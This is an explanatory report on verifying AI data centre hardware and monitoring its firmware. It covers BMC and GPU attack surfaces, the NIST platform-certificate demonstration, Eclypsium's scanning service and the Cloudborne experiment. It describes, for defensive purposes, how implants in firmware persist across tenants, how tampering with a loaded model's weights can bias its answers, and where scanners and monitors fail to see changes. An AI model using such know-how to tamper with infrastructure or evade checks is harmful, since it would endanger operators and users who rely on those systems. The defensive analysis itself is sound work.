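# Supply-chain verification and continuous firmware monitoring of AI data centre hardware

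## What there is to check in an AI server, and who sells the checking

Firmware is software stored on a hardware component that starts and controls that component, beneath the operating system. A server in an AI data centre has dozens of components with firmware, from the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the AI models to the power supplies. A small industry sells two services for checking them. Supply-chain verification checks whether the hardware and its firmware are what the makers shipped. Continuous firmware monitoring repeats part of that check while the machines are in service, because firmware can change after delivery and researchers keep finding flaws in versions that looked sound when purchased.

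### The firmware in one server

NVIDIA sells the DGX B300 as a complete AI server. According to NVIDIA, it contains eight GPUs, two Intel processors, two switch chips that link the GPUs to each other, eight network cards, two data processing units (DPUs, which are network cards with their own general-purpose processors) and ten solid-state drives. One version also has twelve power supplies. Administrators can control the server, even when it is off, through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on its own replaceable module.

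NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* (August 2026) lists firmware for 21 kinds of part. Several kinds occur more than once, and the GPUs, switch chips, network cards, DPUs, drives and power supplies alone come to 42 devices in each server. Much of this firmware comes from other companies, including Broadcom, Intel, Micron and Delta. The monitoring firm Eclypsium quotes NVIDIA as saying that its supercomputers connect tens of thousands of GPUs. A supercomputer with 20,000 GPUs would need 2,500 of these servers and have more than 100,000 devices to check.

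The parts differ a good deal in what they would give an attacker.

| Part | Where its code sits | What someone who controlled it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processors and loads the operating system | Flash memory chip on the motherboard | The operating system as it loads, and whatever runs on it afterwards |
| BMC | Its own flash memory | Power, start-up settings and firmware updates; on some servers, the UEFI chip as well |
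| GPU | Flash memory on the GPU board | Model weights and working data in GPU memory, and the results of calculations |
| Network card | Flash memory on the card | Traffic in and out; server and GPU memory too, where memory protections allow it |
| DPU | Flash memory and storage on the card, including an operating system for its own processors | The storage and management networks, plus whatever a network card can reach |
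| Drive | Usually a reserved area of the drive's own memory | Everything on the drive, and what the server gets back when it reads a file |
| Power supply | Memory inside its controller chips | The server's power, but none of its data |

The BMC deserves the most attention because it gives access to so many of the others. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware. From the BMC, the team got into the server's operating system without any user's password. It also changed settings in the motherboard's flash memory, which let it turn off the check on what the server loads at start-up. A server can have several of these controllers. The B300's GPU tray has a management controller separate from the main one, and NVIDIA's *Appendix* on upgrading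 the BlueField-2, an earlier DPU, covers a BMC on the card itself.

*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a machine learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. Their attack needed no altered firmware, but it shows how little a compromised component with access to that memory would have to change.

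The B300 starts only if at least three of its twelve power supplies are working. A bad firmware update to all of them could therefore stop the machine, but the update could not read a model's weights.

### Why reinstalling the operating system does not help

Reinstalling an operating system rewrites files on a drive but leaves most of the code in the table untouched, because that code is stored on other chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two places where an attack on UEFI can hide: a small start-up partition on the drive and the flash chip on the motherboard. Replacing the drive removes code in the partition but not code in the flash chip.

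Security software has a related problem. It runs on the operating system, which loads after UEFI, so a malicious UEFI could have altered the operating system before the security software starts. The other components run their code on their own processors, in memory that the main processor mostly cannot read. The operating system gets a drive's firmware version from the drive's own firmware, so malicious firmware could report a false version.

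On many servers, a program with administrator rights can read the UEFI flash chip directly, and monitoring products use this access. The BMC is harder to check because it works independently of the operating system and, as NVIDIA notes, often outside the usual security monitoring.

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes two ordinary ways to change firmware on the B300, over the network through the BMC or from the server's operating system. Administrators need both, but an intruder with administrator rights can try them too. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what the component checks before it accepts new code.

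### How a machine checks code

Nearly all of this checking uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the computer's encoding, begins 185f8db3. A firmware monitor reads the code, computes its hash (which engineers call a measurement) and compares it with a reference value, the hash that a genuine, unmodified component should produce. It can also compare the measurement with a baseline, the recorded state of that particular device.

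A match is strong evidence that the code the monitor read is the code the maker released, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an attack. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for a sister server, lists drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, and four different versions of one security chip's firmware. Two healthy servers of the same model can therefore give different measurements, so the monitor needs a list of acceptable values for each part. The same release also changed the keys that determine which start-up code the server accepts, a legitimate update that a monitor should still flag.

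A digital signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has changed it since. The maker hashes the firmware and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage and stops if the check fails. Makers regularly sign firmware that contains a serious flaw, so a valid signature does not mean the firmware is secure.

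Measured boot refuses nothing. It keeps a record of what ran. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and passes the measurement $m$ to a protected chip, often a trusted platform module (TPM), which updates a running value:

$$v_{\text{new}} = H(v_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two inputs end to end. Software can add to the running value but cannot set it to a chosen number. If one stage differs, so does the final value, and later code cannot repair it without restarting the machine. In attestation, the device sends its measurements in a signed report to an outside verifier.

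The component that performs the first check is called the root of trust. Nothing checks it beforehand, and every later check depends on it working correctly. ACM Queue describes one such component, Google's Titan chip, which sits between the flash memory and the main processor. Titan holds the machine in reset while it runs code from its own read-only memory, tests that memory, verifies its own firmware and then verifies the server's. All of these steps depend on the code in Titan's read-only memory, which is covered only by a self-test.

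The B300 also has root-of-trust chips for the BMC, for UEFI and on the GPU tray. NVIDIA's update list includes them with their own version numbers, so the chips that check firmware also run firmware that somebody has to keep current.

A bill of materials lists the components in a product, either software (an SBOM) or hardware (an HBOM). Having this list does not verify the components, but without it an operator who learns of a flaw in shared code cannot easily tell which machines contain that code.

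### From the chip factory to resale

A chip's circuits, and any code in its permanent memory, come from the factory. Firmware checks don't read that layer, so they can miss an alteration there. The assembler then mounts chips from many suppliers on boards. NVIDIA (2026) states in its BlueField-3 release notes that firmware is loaded onto the device at manufacture. An altered image or a substitute part can therefore enter at this stage. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have turned up in global distribution channels. Guo and Tomlinson call the supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and blame the intense demand for AI hardware.

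Anyone who handles a server during shipping has physical access to it and could rewrite a flash chip, swap a part or add one. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a US National Security Agency document describing how agency staff intercepted shipments of network equipment and installed implants (malicious code or hardware that gives lasting access) before sending the equipment on. The operator's main defence is an acceptance check, an inspection on delivery before the machine enters service. It works best with records the maker took before the machine left the factory.

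Once a server is in service, the people who can alter it are the operator's administrators, anyone who steals their credentials, and sometimes the customers. Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, an arrangement known as bare metal. Guo and Tomlinson give this and a successful attack on the BMC as the two ways in which attacks on UEFI become feasible in an AI data centre. If a tenant managed to leave code in the firmware, it would still be there when the next tenant arrived, even if the operator had erased the drives.

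A used server comes with less paperwork than a new one, and with whatever firmware and settings its last owner left. The buyer may have no baseline from before the sale, but can still compare the server with the maker's reference values if the maker still publishes them.

### Four questions that people run together

"Is this server secure?" hides at least four questions, and a good answer to one of them says little about the rest.

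1. Is the part genuine?
2. Is its firmware unmodified?
3. Is that firmware free of known flaws?
4. Is it behaving properly now?

A matching firmware hash doesn't prove that a network card is genuine, because a counterfeit can carry an exact copy of the real card's firmware. A genuine card can also carry altered firmware. Verifying that a part is genuine requires either inspecting it closely or checking for something a counterfeiter cannot easily copy, such as a secret key inside the chip.

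Finding known flaws takes yet another kind of evidence. Dell's *DSA-2026-121*, a security notice on NVIDIA network hardware, lists ConnectX-8 firmware earlier than version 40.46.3048 as vulnerable. A card running an older version could be genuine, with the maker's valid signature and the correct hash for that version, and still be open to attack. An operator finds the problem by comparing the card's firmware version with the notice. The August package for the B300 has version 40.48.1132, which is later than the cutoff. A device that passes this check one day can fail it the next without having changed, if somebody publishes a new flaw.

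Present behaviour is the hardest of the four to establish. In October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack that altered a loaded model in less than a minute. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the result as invisible to traditional security controls. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) explains that many layers of software, firmware and management hardware control a running model, and that tampering with any of them could bias its output. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that in one scenario the changed weights raised a model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

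The report calls the problem "an integrity gap" between what was loaded and what is now producing answers, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). A check at start-up would miss a change made after loading, and NVIDIA says attestation of its GPUs for confidential work typically happens once, at start-up.

Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to treat its account of the danger with some caution. Still, NVIDIA took part in the work, and 何 reports that two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that strong memory-access protections block these routes. The findings and NVIDIA's reply can both be true, since the protections presumably help only where an operator has them switched on and working.

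### Who sells the checking

The firms in this market are easiest to tell apart by what they inspect.

Some companies inspect live devices. Eclypsium covers GPUs, servers, BMCs and network equipment, and compares what it finds with a database of more than 30 million known-good pieces of device code. It offers checks from delivery through to disposal, including between one customer and the next. FirmGuard's *Securing LLMs Starts at the Hardware & Firmware Layer* also warns about BMCs and GPU firmware, but it describes a narrower product, which monitors the integrity of BIOS firmware (BIOS is the older name for what UEFI does). That is one of the 21 kinds of part on a B300. A buyer could easily miss this difference if both companies call their product "firmware monitoring".

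Binarly, NetRise and Finite State analyse firmware files. Their tools unpack an image, list its components and look for flaws, and they can do so before anyone has bought the device. This is very well suited to checking for known flaws, but it cannot establish that a particular server is running the analysed file.

runZero looks from the network. Its scanner finds devices by how they respond, management interfaces included, and so can turn up a BMC that the operator had forgotten or had left within reach of people who should have no access to it. From there it sees what the interface reveals about itself, which is a long way short of the code in the flash chip.

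Review laboratories, such as the security consultancy NCC Group, read a maker's source code under contract. They can find unpublished flaws, which comparing version numbers cannot do. Their conclusions apply to the version they read, and somebody else has to check whether the machines in the racks run that version.

A few companies examine the physical parts. Sepio identifies hardware by its electrical characteristics, and Cybord analyses images of the components placed on circuit boards during assembly. These methods help determine whether a part is genuine, even when its firmware is a perfect copy. They would not detect altered code on a genuine chip.

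## The NIST demonstration: verifying a computer from factory to use

Checking whether a server's parts are genuine requires a trustworthy record of which parts the maker installed. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022, NIST Special Publication 1800-34) describes a NIST project that created such records and tried them out on laptops and servers. The maker lists a computer's parts at the factory and signs the list. The buyer compares the list with the machine on delivery, and the owner can repeat the comparison for as long as the machine is in use.

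The method came partly from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had tampered with equipment in transit. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the NSA spent two years developing the software and standards with Intel and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips.

Dell, HP Inc., Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel contributed computers to NIST's project, and Seagate contributed hard drives. Eclypsium supplied its firmware scanner, the NSA supplied its certificate-checking software, and IBM and Archer supplied the programs that collected alerts and kept the inventory. The team began with laptops and then added three servers, one from Dell, one from HPE and one built on an Intel board. None of them was an AI server, and the guide describes no checks on GPUs.

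### The maker records the parts

In the first scenario, the maker produces a platform certificate, which is the signed list of parts. It gives details of each component, such as the manufacturer, model and serial number. It also identifies the computer's security chip, the TPM. Each TPM has its own secret key, and the chip's maker issues a certificate for that key. The platform certificate lists the chip's certificate as its "holder". In one of HP's test certificates, for example, the holder is an Infineon TPM and one of the listed components is an HP chassis.

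This link makes two kinds of forgery difficult. Editing the list to include a counterfeit part invalidates the maker's signature, and a genuine certificate copied onto another computer won't match that computer's TPM.

Dell also links its server to the list of parts through a private key, which the server's BMC generates during assembly. Dell signs a certificate that ties the key to the list, and the buyer's tool later challenges the BMC to prove that it still holds the key. HPE's server has a similar permanent identity, with a private key that cannot leave the TPM.

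Intel's programme, Transparent Supply Chain, records more about where the parts came from. Its factory tool produces a separate file with part numbers, batch and lot numbers, and sourcing information. If a supplier announced that one batch was bad, an owner with these files could identify the machines that contained its parts.

These checks depend on the factory, because a certificate records what was in the computer when the factory scanned it. If a counterfeit part had already reached the production line, the certificate would list it like any other part. The buyer also has to trust that nobody has stolen the maker's signing key.

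### The buyer checks the delivery

The second scenario is an acceptance check on a computer that arrived through channels the buyer cannot verify, such as a shop. Diamond and colleagues recommend isolating the machine until it passes. The administrator gets the certificate from the computer itself or, in Intel's programme, from a website. The administrator's tools then check the certificate's signature, read which parts are in the machine and compare them with the certificate's list. A machine that passes goes into the organisation's inventory.

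The Dell and HPE servers ran these checks from a temporary operating system loaded over the network, so the result did not depend on the drive's contents, although it still depended on UEFI.

Comparing parts does not establish that their firmware is unmodified. Eclypsium's scanner partly filled this gap by flagging unexpected or outdated firmware versions. Diamond and colleagues suggest that makers could also supply signed reference values for the firmware as shipped.

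Seagate's drives showed how that might work for one part. The server sends the drive a random number, and the drive returns a signed message containing hashes of its firmware. The team could check those hashes only because its contacts had given it the correct values. An ordinary buyer would need Seagate to publish them.

### A server with the wrong network card

Suppose a Dell server arrives with a different network card from the one in its certificate. Dell (2020) describes the relevant checks in a guide to its tool, Secured Component Verification (SCV). They would come out like this:

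| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dell's signature on the certificate | Pass | Nobody has edited the certificate |
| Private key in the BMC | Pass | The server still has its original BMC |
| Serial number of the TPM's certificate | Match | The server still has its original TPM |
| Network card | Mismatch | The card differs from the one on the list |

Only the last check fails. The tool identifies the card and shows the expected and detected parts. A firmware scan might find nothing wrong, because the new card could be a genuine product running its maker's signed firmware.

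The mismatch does not tell the buyer who changed the card or why, and there are several innocent explanations.

- A reseller fitted a different card, or a technician replaced a faulty one. Dell's guide says SCV does not support either case.
- The factory substituted the card after recording the parts. Dell validates the certificate before shipping, so this ought to be rare.
- Somebody had already divided the card into virtual network ports, which SCV checks too. Dell advises running the tool before enabling them.

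Other settings, such as disabled USB ports, can cause failures elsewhere in the results. Dell also tells administrators to run the tool before connecting any external storage. A sensible buyer would rule out the settings first, then ask the seller for a record of the substitution and compare the serial number on it with the card's. If nobody can account for the card, the server should stay off the network.

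A swap that produces no mismatch is more worrying. The comparison relies largely on what each part reports about itself, so a counterfeit card that reported the original's model and serial number could pass. NCC Group's *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021), an outside review of the tool, noted that many component makers did not yet offer strong proof of a part's identity. A hidden chip that reported nothing would not appear in the inventory, which is the central difficulty in the Supermicro spy-chip allegation.

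The makers' tools also differ in how much they help after a failure. *What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?*, by Prowess Consulting, compared Dell's tool with HPE's, using one matching and one mismatched configuration for each. Dell's tool named the wrong part, while HPE's reported only that the components had failed verification. Dell hosts the comparison on its website. The headline result, 31 seconds for Dell's tool against 659 for HPE's, is less impressive than it looks because 531 of HPE's seconds were spent installing the tool and downloading certificates.

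### The owner checks again

The third scenario repeats the checks on machines already in use. On the laptops, management software ran the parts comparison and raised an alert if the comparison failed. HP's laptops also reported suspicious events, such as repeated attempts to change firmware settings. When someone removed the cover of one, the laptop locked itself until an administrator intervened.

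While the servers were in use, the project checked their firmware. Eclypsium's software scanned for changed or outdated versions, as its commercial service does continuously across a fleet, and the team tracked the hashes from the Seagate drives attached to the Intel server. The project demonstrated repeated parts comparisons only on laptops. This omission matters for data centres because technicians there often replace failed parts.

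Legitimate repairs are the main complication. A new memory module makes a computer differ from its original certificate, so every later check fails until somebody updates the record. The Trusted Computing Group's solution is a delta certificate, a signed addition that lists what changed and refers to the original. The owner normally issues it. In Intel's programme, the administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel generates a new certificate. For Dell's servers, a Dell technician creates a new list and the company signs it.

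These arrangements put trust in different people. If the owner issues delta certificates, an administrator who can approve a repair can also approve a malicious swap. Dell's arrangement takes that power away from the owner's staff, but routine repairs then require a Dell technician with special tools.

Firmware updates require a similar decision. Eclypsium's scanner detected ordinary manufacturer updates when the team installed them, but somebody still has to know which updates the organisation had planned.

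### What the tests did not measure

The project showed that certificates from several manufacturers followed a common standard, that the checking tools could read them, and that a failed check in one program produced an alert in another. It did not measure how often the checks catch real tampering.

The team simulated its component swaps. It gave Intel's tool the parts list for a different computer, then the wrong certificate, and validation failed both times, as it should. In another test, the team changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the monitoring detected the change. These cases are easy because nothing in the machine was designed to evade detection. Diamond and colleagues state that their evaluation was not a red-team exercise (a test in which experts play the attacker), and that some of the tools were proofs of concept that nobody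 had yet commercialised.

The guide doesn't report a false-alarm rate either. An operator with 2,500 servers and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have 25 healthy machines to investigate every time it checked the fleet, and its staff would soon start to ignore the alerts.

The percentages in the guide, including a 40% chance of undetected compromise, are not results but part of an invented example of how a company might assess its risks.

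The lack of measurements extends well beyond this project. Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, report that participants at a February 2024 NIST meeting called for more standardised security metrics and said the return on supply-chain security spending was still difficult to quantify. It is hard to see how anyone could quantify that return without detection rates.

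### Platform certificates on AI servers

At least one maker now offers this kind of check on AI servers. Dell (2025) lists SCV as a security feature of the XE9780, which can hold eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and of the earlier XE9680. Dell still maintains the tool, and its *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* support page has release notes for version 2.9.0 from September 2026. But a certificate may not ship with every server. The 2020 version of SCV needed its own licence, and Prowess Consulting describes it as something the customer orders with the server.

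The certificate may not cover the GPUs, which are the server's most valuable parts. Dell's May 2023 list of supported components includes processors, network cards and add-on cards but does not name GPUs. The XE9780's GPUs are modules in a separate tray, so "add-on cards" may not include them. The list is older than the server, and Dell may have extended it since. The 2020 guide also excluded InfiniBand, a type of networking that many AI clusters use.

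Resale is a bigger gap, because in 2023 Dell's tool still did not support servers bought through resellers or servers with replaced parts. Buyers of these servers had the most reason to check them. NIST designed its acceptance check for computers from sources the buyer cannot verify, and the guide's example of an attack involves counterfeit parts in servers from a reseller.

There is less evidence from other makers. HPE listed platform certificates and its verification tool among its server security features in 2024, but Prowess Consulting found that the tool worked only on selected ProLiant models. It is therefore unclear whether HPE's AI servers have the certificates or the tool. Intel still offers Transparent Supply Chain, but it planned to launch its newer programme, Assured Supply Chain, on processors for business laptops and desktops (Intel, 2025).

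Dell advertises SCV as "NIST 1800-34 aligned". The label describes how the product works and is not a certification. NIST's guide is voluntary, and NIST states that naming a product in it does not imply endorsement.

The NSA's software can now check platform certificates and signed reference values for firmware, the second of which is one of the features that NIST's team wanted. Its project page, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, still describes it as a prototype not intended for production. Dell's *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* nevertheless directs PC buyers to this software if they want to check a certificate themselves instead of using Dell's service.

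## Eclypsium: how a monitoring service inspects a fleet

The NIST team ran Eclypsium's firmware scanner on a few laptops and servers. Eclypsium sells the same kind of scan as an ongoing service for whole fleets, including those in AI data centres. Its core is still the two parts listed in NIST's guide: a scanner that collects data from each machine, and a central analytics service that compares the data with records of what should be there.

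Eclypsium (2021) offered to inspect the UEFI, BMCs, drives and network parts of ordinary servers. Version 4.0 of the service, which Eclypsium (2025) announced on 10 June 2025, added NVIDIA GPUs and the servers built around them. In December Eclypsium (2025) released version 4.2, which compares devices with a reference profile and flags any that differ. Version 4.3, released in March 2026, also monitors PCIe devices, the cards and modules that plug into a server's main internal connection, so it can flag a card that should not be there. Eclypsium (2026) says it monitors hundreds of thousands of devices, but that total includes ordinary servers, network equipment and end-user devices as well as GPU servers.

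### One scan, from request to upload

Lenovo resells the product and publishes some of its documentation. According to Lenovo's *Eclypsium Frequently Asked Questions*, the scanner on a server consists of an application, a background service and a kernel driver. A kernel driver runs with the operating system's highest privileges and can communicate directly with the hardware. An operator can install the scanner permanently or run it once and remove it.

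The permanent version contacts the analytics service every 30 minutes by default to see whether anyone has scheduled a scan. If so, the driver collects:

- the machine's name, network addresses, operating system and list of hardware
- settings in the processor and chipset, including the ones that protect the firmware from being overwritten
- firmware, including the UEFI image, and the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system)
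- the start-up code on plug-in cards
- the TPM's running values from measured boot

The scanner then sends the data over an encrypted connection to the analytics service. Eclypsium hosts a separate copy of that service in the cloud for each customer, and an operator can also run it on its own premises (Eclypsium, 2024).

The half-hour interval is between contacts, not full scans. Lenovo describes the copying of whole firmware images as infrequent, for example "once or twice a month". Operators can change the schedule, and Eclypsium suggests scanning production servers each time they start up. On that schedule, a server that ran for two months without a restart would go unscanned for that time.

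Eclypsium has two other ways to collect data, neither of which installs software on the machine. It can query servers over the network through Redfish, a standard interface that most modern BMCs provide. It logs in to switches, routers and firewalls through SSH (a standard way to control a computer remotely) or the maker's own management interface.

The word "agentless" in Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document for the US military, presumably refers to these remote methods. An agent is a program that stays on each machine to monitor it, and Eclypsium promises checks that don't use GPU time or disturb a training run. But a remote query gets less information than the driver does. Redfish's firmware inventory mainly gives names and version numbers, which the BMC supplies. Eclypsium has not published a comparison of what its remote and installed scans can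 read, so a buyer who wants both "agentless" and "integrity" should ask whether one scan provides both.

### Code the scanner can copy, and code it can't

Because altered firmware can report a false version, it matters whether the scanner can copy a component's code and hash it for itself. For a server like the DGX B300, what Eclypsium has made public comes to this:

| Part | What a scan gets |
|---|---|
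| UEFI | A copy of the code, in most cases |
| BMC | Version and settings; on many current models, no copy of the code |
| Plug-in cards | A copy of the start-up code that the main processor runs; for the firmware that the card itself runs, not public |
| GPU | A list of its several pieces of firmware; how the scanner obtains it is not public |
| Drives and network cards | Firmware information; whether this includes a copy of the code is not public |
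| DPU | Not public; in March 2026 Eclypsium listed appliances based on NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs as a planned expansion |
| Power supplies | Absent from the published lists |

Eclypsium doesn't publish its full list of supported hardware but offers to supply it on request. According to the 2023 datasheet, the level of detail varies by vendor and model.

The BMC is the most worrying row because it controls so much of the server. In Eclypsium's *Securing the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a podcast recorded eight days after the launch of version 4.0, the company's Paul Asadoorian explained that software can usually copy the flash chip that holds UEFI but not the one that holds the BMC's firmware. His team analyses the BMC firmware file before anyone installs it, so what is running on the BMC could be different. His colleague Wes Dobry added that some older BMC chips did allow copying. On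 newer ones, an administrator can write an update but can't read it back.

Dobry wanted the makers to provide a hash of the running firmware that he could verify and track for changes. He also mentioned his own project to put monitoring software inside the BMC. Eclypsium promises on its current product page to verify the integrity of management controllers. The company may have solved the problem since the podcast, or it may be able to verify only certain models, but it has not published a method that would show which.

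Other defences don't fill the gap very well. Eclypsium's *Securing Your Data Center Servers at the Component Level* quotes advice from the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that antivirus software and even TPM attestation are ineffective against a compromised BMC.

### What the readings are compared with

The analytics service first looks for known implants, meaning code or settings that researchers have linked to an attack. This check produces the clearest alerts, but it only works on malware that someone has already discovered. Version 4.2, for example, added detection for HybridPetya, ransomware that can bypass secure boot, after researchers had identified it.

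The second comparison is with Eclypsium's collection of known-good firmware, which comes from the manufacturers. If a hash is missing from the collection, the operator sees an "unknown binary" (a binary is a file of machine code). Lenovo's *About Integrity Failures and Device Tampering* gives several innocent reasons for this. The manufacturer may sell in low volumes, Eclypsium may not regularly monitor it, or Eclypsium may still be evaluating the firmware. An operator that receives a new model of AI server early would presumably encounter the last reason quite often.

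The size of the collection is unclear. Eclypsium counted more than 12 million binaries in 2024 and 15 million known-good firmware images in its 2026 document for the military. In March 2026 it claimed to have analysed over 30 million binaries, and it now describes over 30 million as known-good. The figures may differ partly because the company counts different things, since one firmware package can contain from 10 to 19,950 files. Analysing a file also does not establish that it is good. The total matters less to an operator than the share of its own firmware that the collection covers, and Eclypsium has not published that share for any AI server.

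The collection also depends on the makers. If an attacker got malicious code into a maker's official release, that release's hash would enter the collection with all the others.

The third comparison is with the operator's baseline for the device. This is the strictest test, because it flags any change in firmware or settings, including a routine update from the maker. It also flags somebody switching off the firmware's write protection, even if the firmware itself is unchanged, and Lenovo notes that such a change could be preparation for an implant. But if the server was already compromised when the baseline was taken, the baseline would include the implant. The known-good collection can catch the implant if the scanner can read the code, and the reference profiles can catch it if the other servers of the same model are clean.

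The service also checks firmware versions and settings against published flaws and looks for suspicious features in unfamiliar code. Lenovo gives the example of UEFI firmware that contains a driver for NTFS, the Windows file system. UEFI does not ordinarily need to read Windows files, but malware designed to alter Windows would.

Lenovo's *Solution Overview* describes another check, which compares readings of the same firmware obtained by independent methods. For instance, a copy of the UEFI image should be consistent with the measurements that the TPM recorded at start-up, so an implant would have to falsify both to stay hidden. This is probably the best way for a software scanner to detect firmware that returns false readings, but many parts have no second source of readings to compare.

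### What happens after an alert

In Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*, Brian Dunphy, Eclypsium's head of products, said the service gives each device a single verdict and lets security staff look at the components and files behind it. The service also sends alerts to the operator's SIEM, the system where its security team collects warnings from all its tools.

Suppose the service reports an unknown binary in the UEFI of one server. The operator would check whether anyone had updated that server that day, then check whether the operator's other servers of the same model contained a file with the same hash, and then ask the maker whether the file was genuine. If the maker didn't recognise it, the operator should take the server out of service and leave its flash chip untouched, because reinstalling the firmware would destroy the evidence. Eclypsium's staff will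 also investigate for a fee, according to the company's *Service Offerings* (2026).

A known flaw is easier to deal with because an update usually fixes it. Eclypsium can schedule and install firmware updates automatically on some hardware. After each update, the operator has to approve a new baseline.

### Cloudborne: a server that changed hands

The main evidence for scanning servers between customers is an experiment that Eclypsium published in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne. The company tested whether someone could rent a whole server from a cloud provider, alter its firmware and leave the change in place for the next customer. It chose IBM's SoftLayer service for its simple logistics and access to hardware, then noticed that SoftLayer used some Supermicro servers that Eclypsium already knew were vulnerable.

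Eclypsium describes renting a server, confirming that its BMC had the latest available firmware, and noting the machine's serial numbers. The researchers then flipped one bit in a comment in a text file within the BMC firmware, which changed the firmware's hash but not its behaviour. They also added a user account with administrative access to the BMC, then returned the server.

IBM's reclamation process prepared the machine for its next customer. The researchers then ordered more servers from a different account until they received the same one again, which was easier because that data centre had few machines of the type. They confirmed the match by its serial number.

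| What the first customer left | After reclamation |
|---|---|
| Extra BMC user account | Gone |
| Altered BMC firmware | Still there |
| BMC activity logs | Still there |
| BMC root password | Unchanged |

IBM had therefore removed the account without reinstalling the firmware. A malicious customer could have left an implant instead of a flipped bit. The unchanged root password would have helped them regain control later, and the new customer could have learned something about the previous one from the logs.

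IBM confirmed the problem but disagreed with Eclypsium about its severity. In its bulletin, *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), IBM acknowledged that an attacker could overwrite the BMC firmware, return the server and use the firmware against the next user. It rated the severity as low, citing the BMC's limited processing power and memory. Eclypsium rated the same flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, arguing that even a slow BMC has access to the server's files and memory. Eclypsium's argument is stronger, because an implant needs very little computing power to steal a password or disable a server. However, the experiment showed only that a harmless change survived, and nobody reported finding a malicious one.

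IBM's remedy was to reinstall the firmware between customers. Eclypsium told Tech Monitor that on the morning of 26 February, the day it published, it still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud despite the reported reinstallation.

The flipped bit in the altered server was in a comment, so the version number presumably stayed the same and a monitoring service that checked only versions would have found nothing. A hash of the code would have revealed the change at once. The researchers could take that hash because this particular BMC let them copy its firmware. On the newer BMCs that Dobry described, a scanner on the server could not read the code back, so the same alteration might go unnoticed.

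Eclypsium now markets checking hardware between customers as one of the main uses of its AI product. *Securing AI Data Centers* (2025) recommends validating GPUs before leasing them to new customers, and on its current product page the company promises to return hardware to paying use "in minutes rather than days". Operators have good reason to want this check, because customers who rent whole GPU servers often get deep access to the hardware. Altered GPU firmware is also not hard to obtain. Dobry bought a server for his home and found that he needed firmware modified by a third party to unlock all of its GPU's functions, which made him doubt anything that would run on the server afterwards.

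It is safer to reinstall the BMC firmware after every customer, whatever the scan finds, and then scan to confirm that the installation worked. This still assumes that the old firmware does not block its replacement.

### Forty false alarms a day

Now take an invented fleet of 10,000 servers with 40 components each. (Eclypsium estimates up to 30 updatable components in a typical data centre server, and the DGX B300 has more than 40.) Suppose that on any given day each component has a 0.01% chance of a false mismatch, meaning an alert about firmware that is perfectly genuine. That sounds like an excellent error rate. It gives

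$$10{,}000 \times 40 \times 0.0001 = 40$$

false alerts a day. Suppose also that there is one real implant in the fleet and that the service has a 90% chance of detecting it that day. The expected number of true alerts is 0.9, so the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 40} \approx 2.2\%$$

About 98% of the alerts are false. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the team needs 20 working hours a day to clear them.

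A more sensitive detector hardly helps. If the service caught the implant every time, the share would rise only to 2.4%. Better reference values help enormously, because they remove the false mismatches:

| Chance of a false mismatch, per component per day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40 | 2.2% |
| 0.001% | 4 | 18% |
| 0.0001% | 0.4 | 69% |

This is why it matters so much whether makers publish hashes for every version they ship, and how quickly a monitoring firm adds them to its collection. An easier way to cut the number of alerts is the product's High Confidence Mode, which hides some unknown binaries and which Lenovo recommends for reducing false positives. If it cut false alerts from 40 to 4 but also cut detection from 90% to 50%, the share of true alerts would rise to 11%, but the service would miss half the implants. Lenovo notes that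 this mode still flags code that fails the separate analysis for suspicious features, so the real loss of detection may be smaller. Eclypsium has published no figure for that loss.

The example generously assumes one implant on the day in question. If an implant appeared once a year, the same service would produce 14,600 false alerts that year and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so only about one alert in 16,000 would be true.

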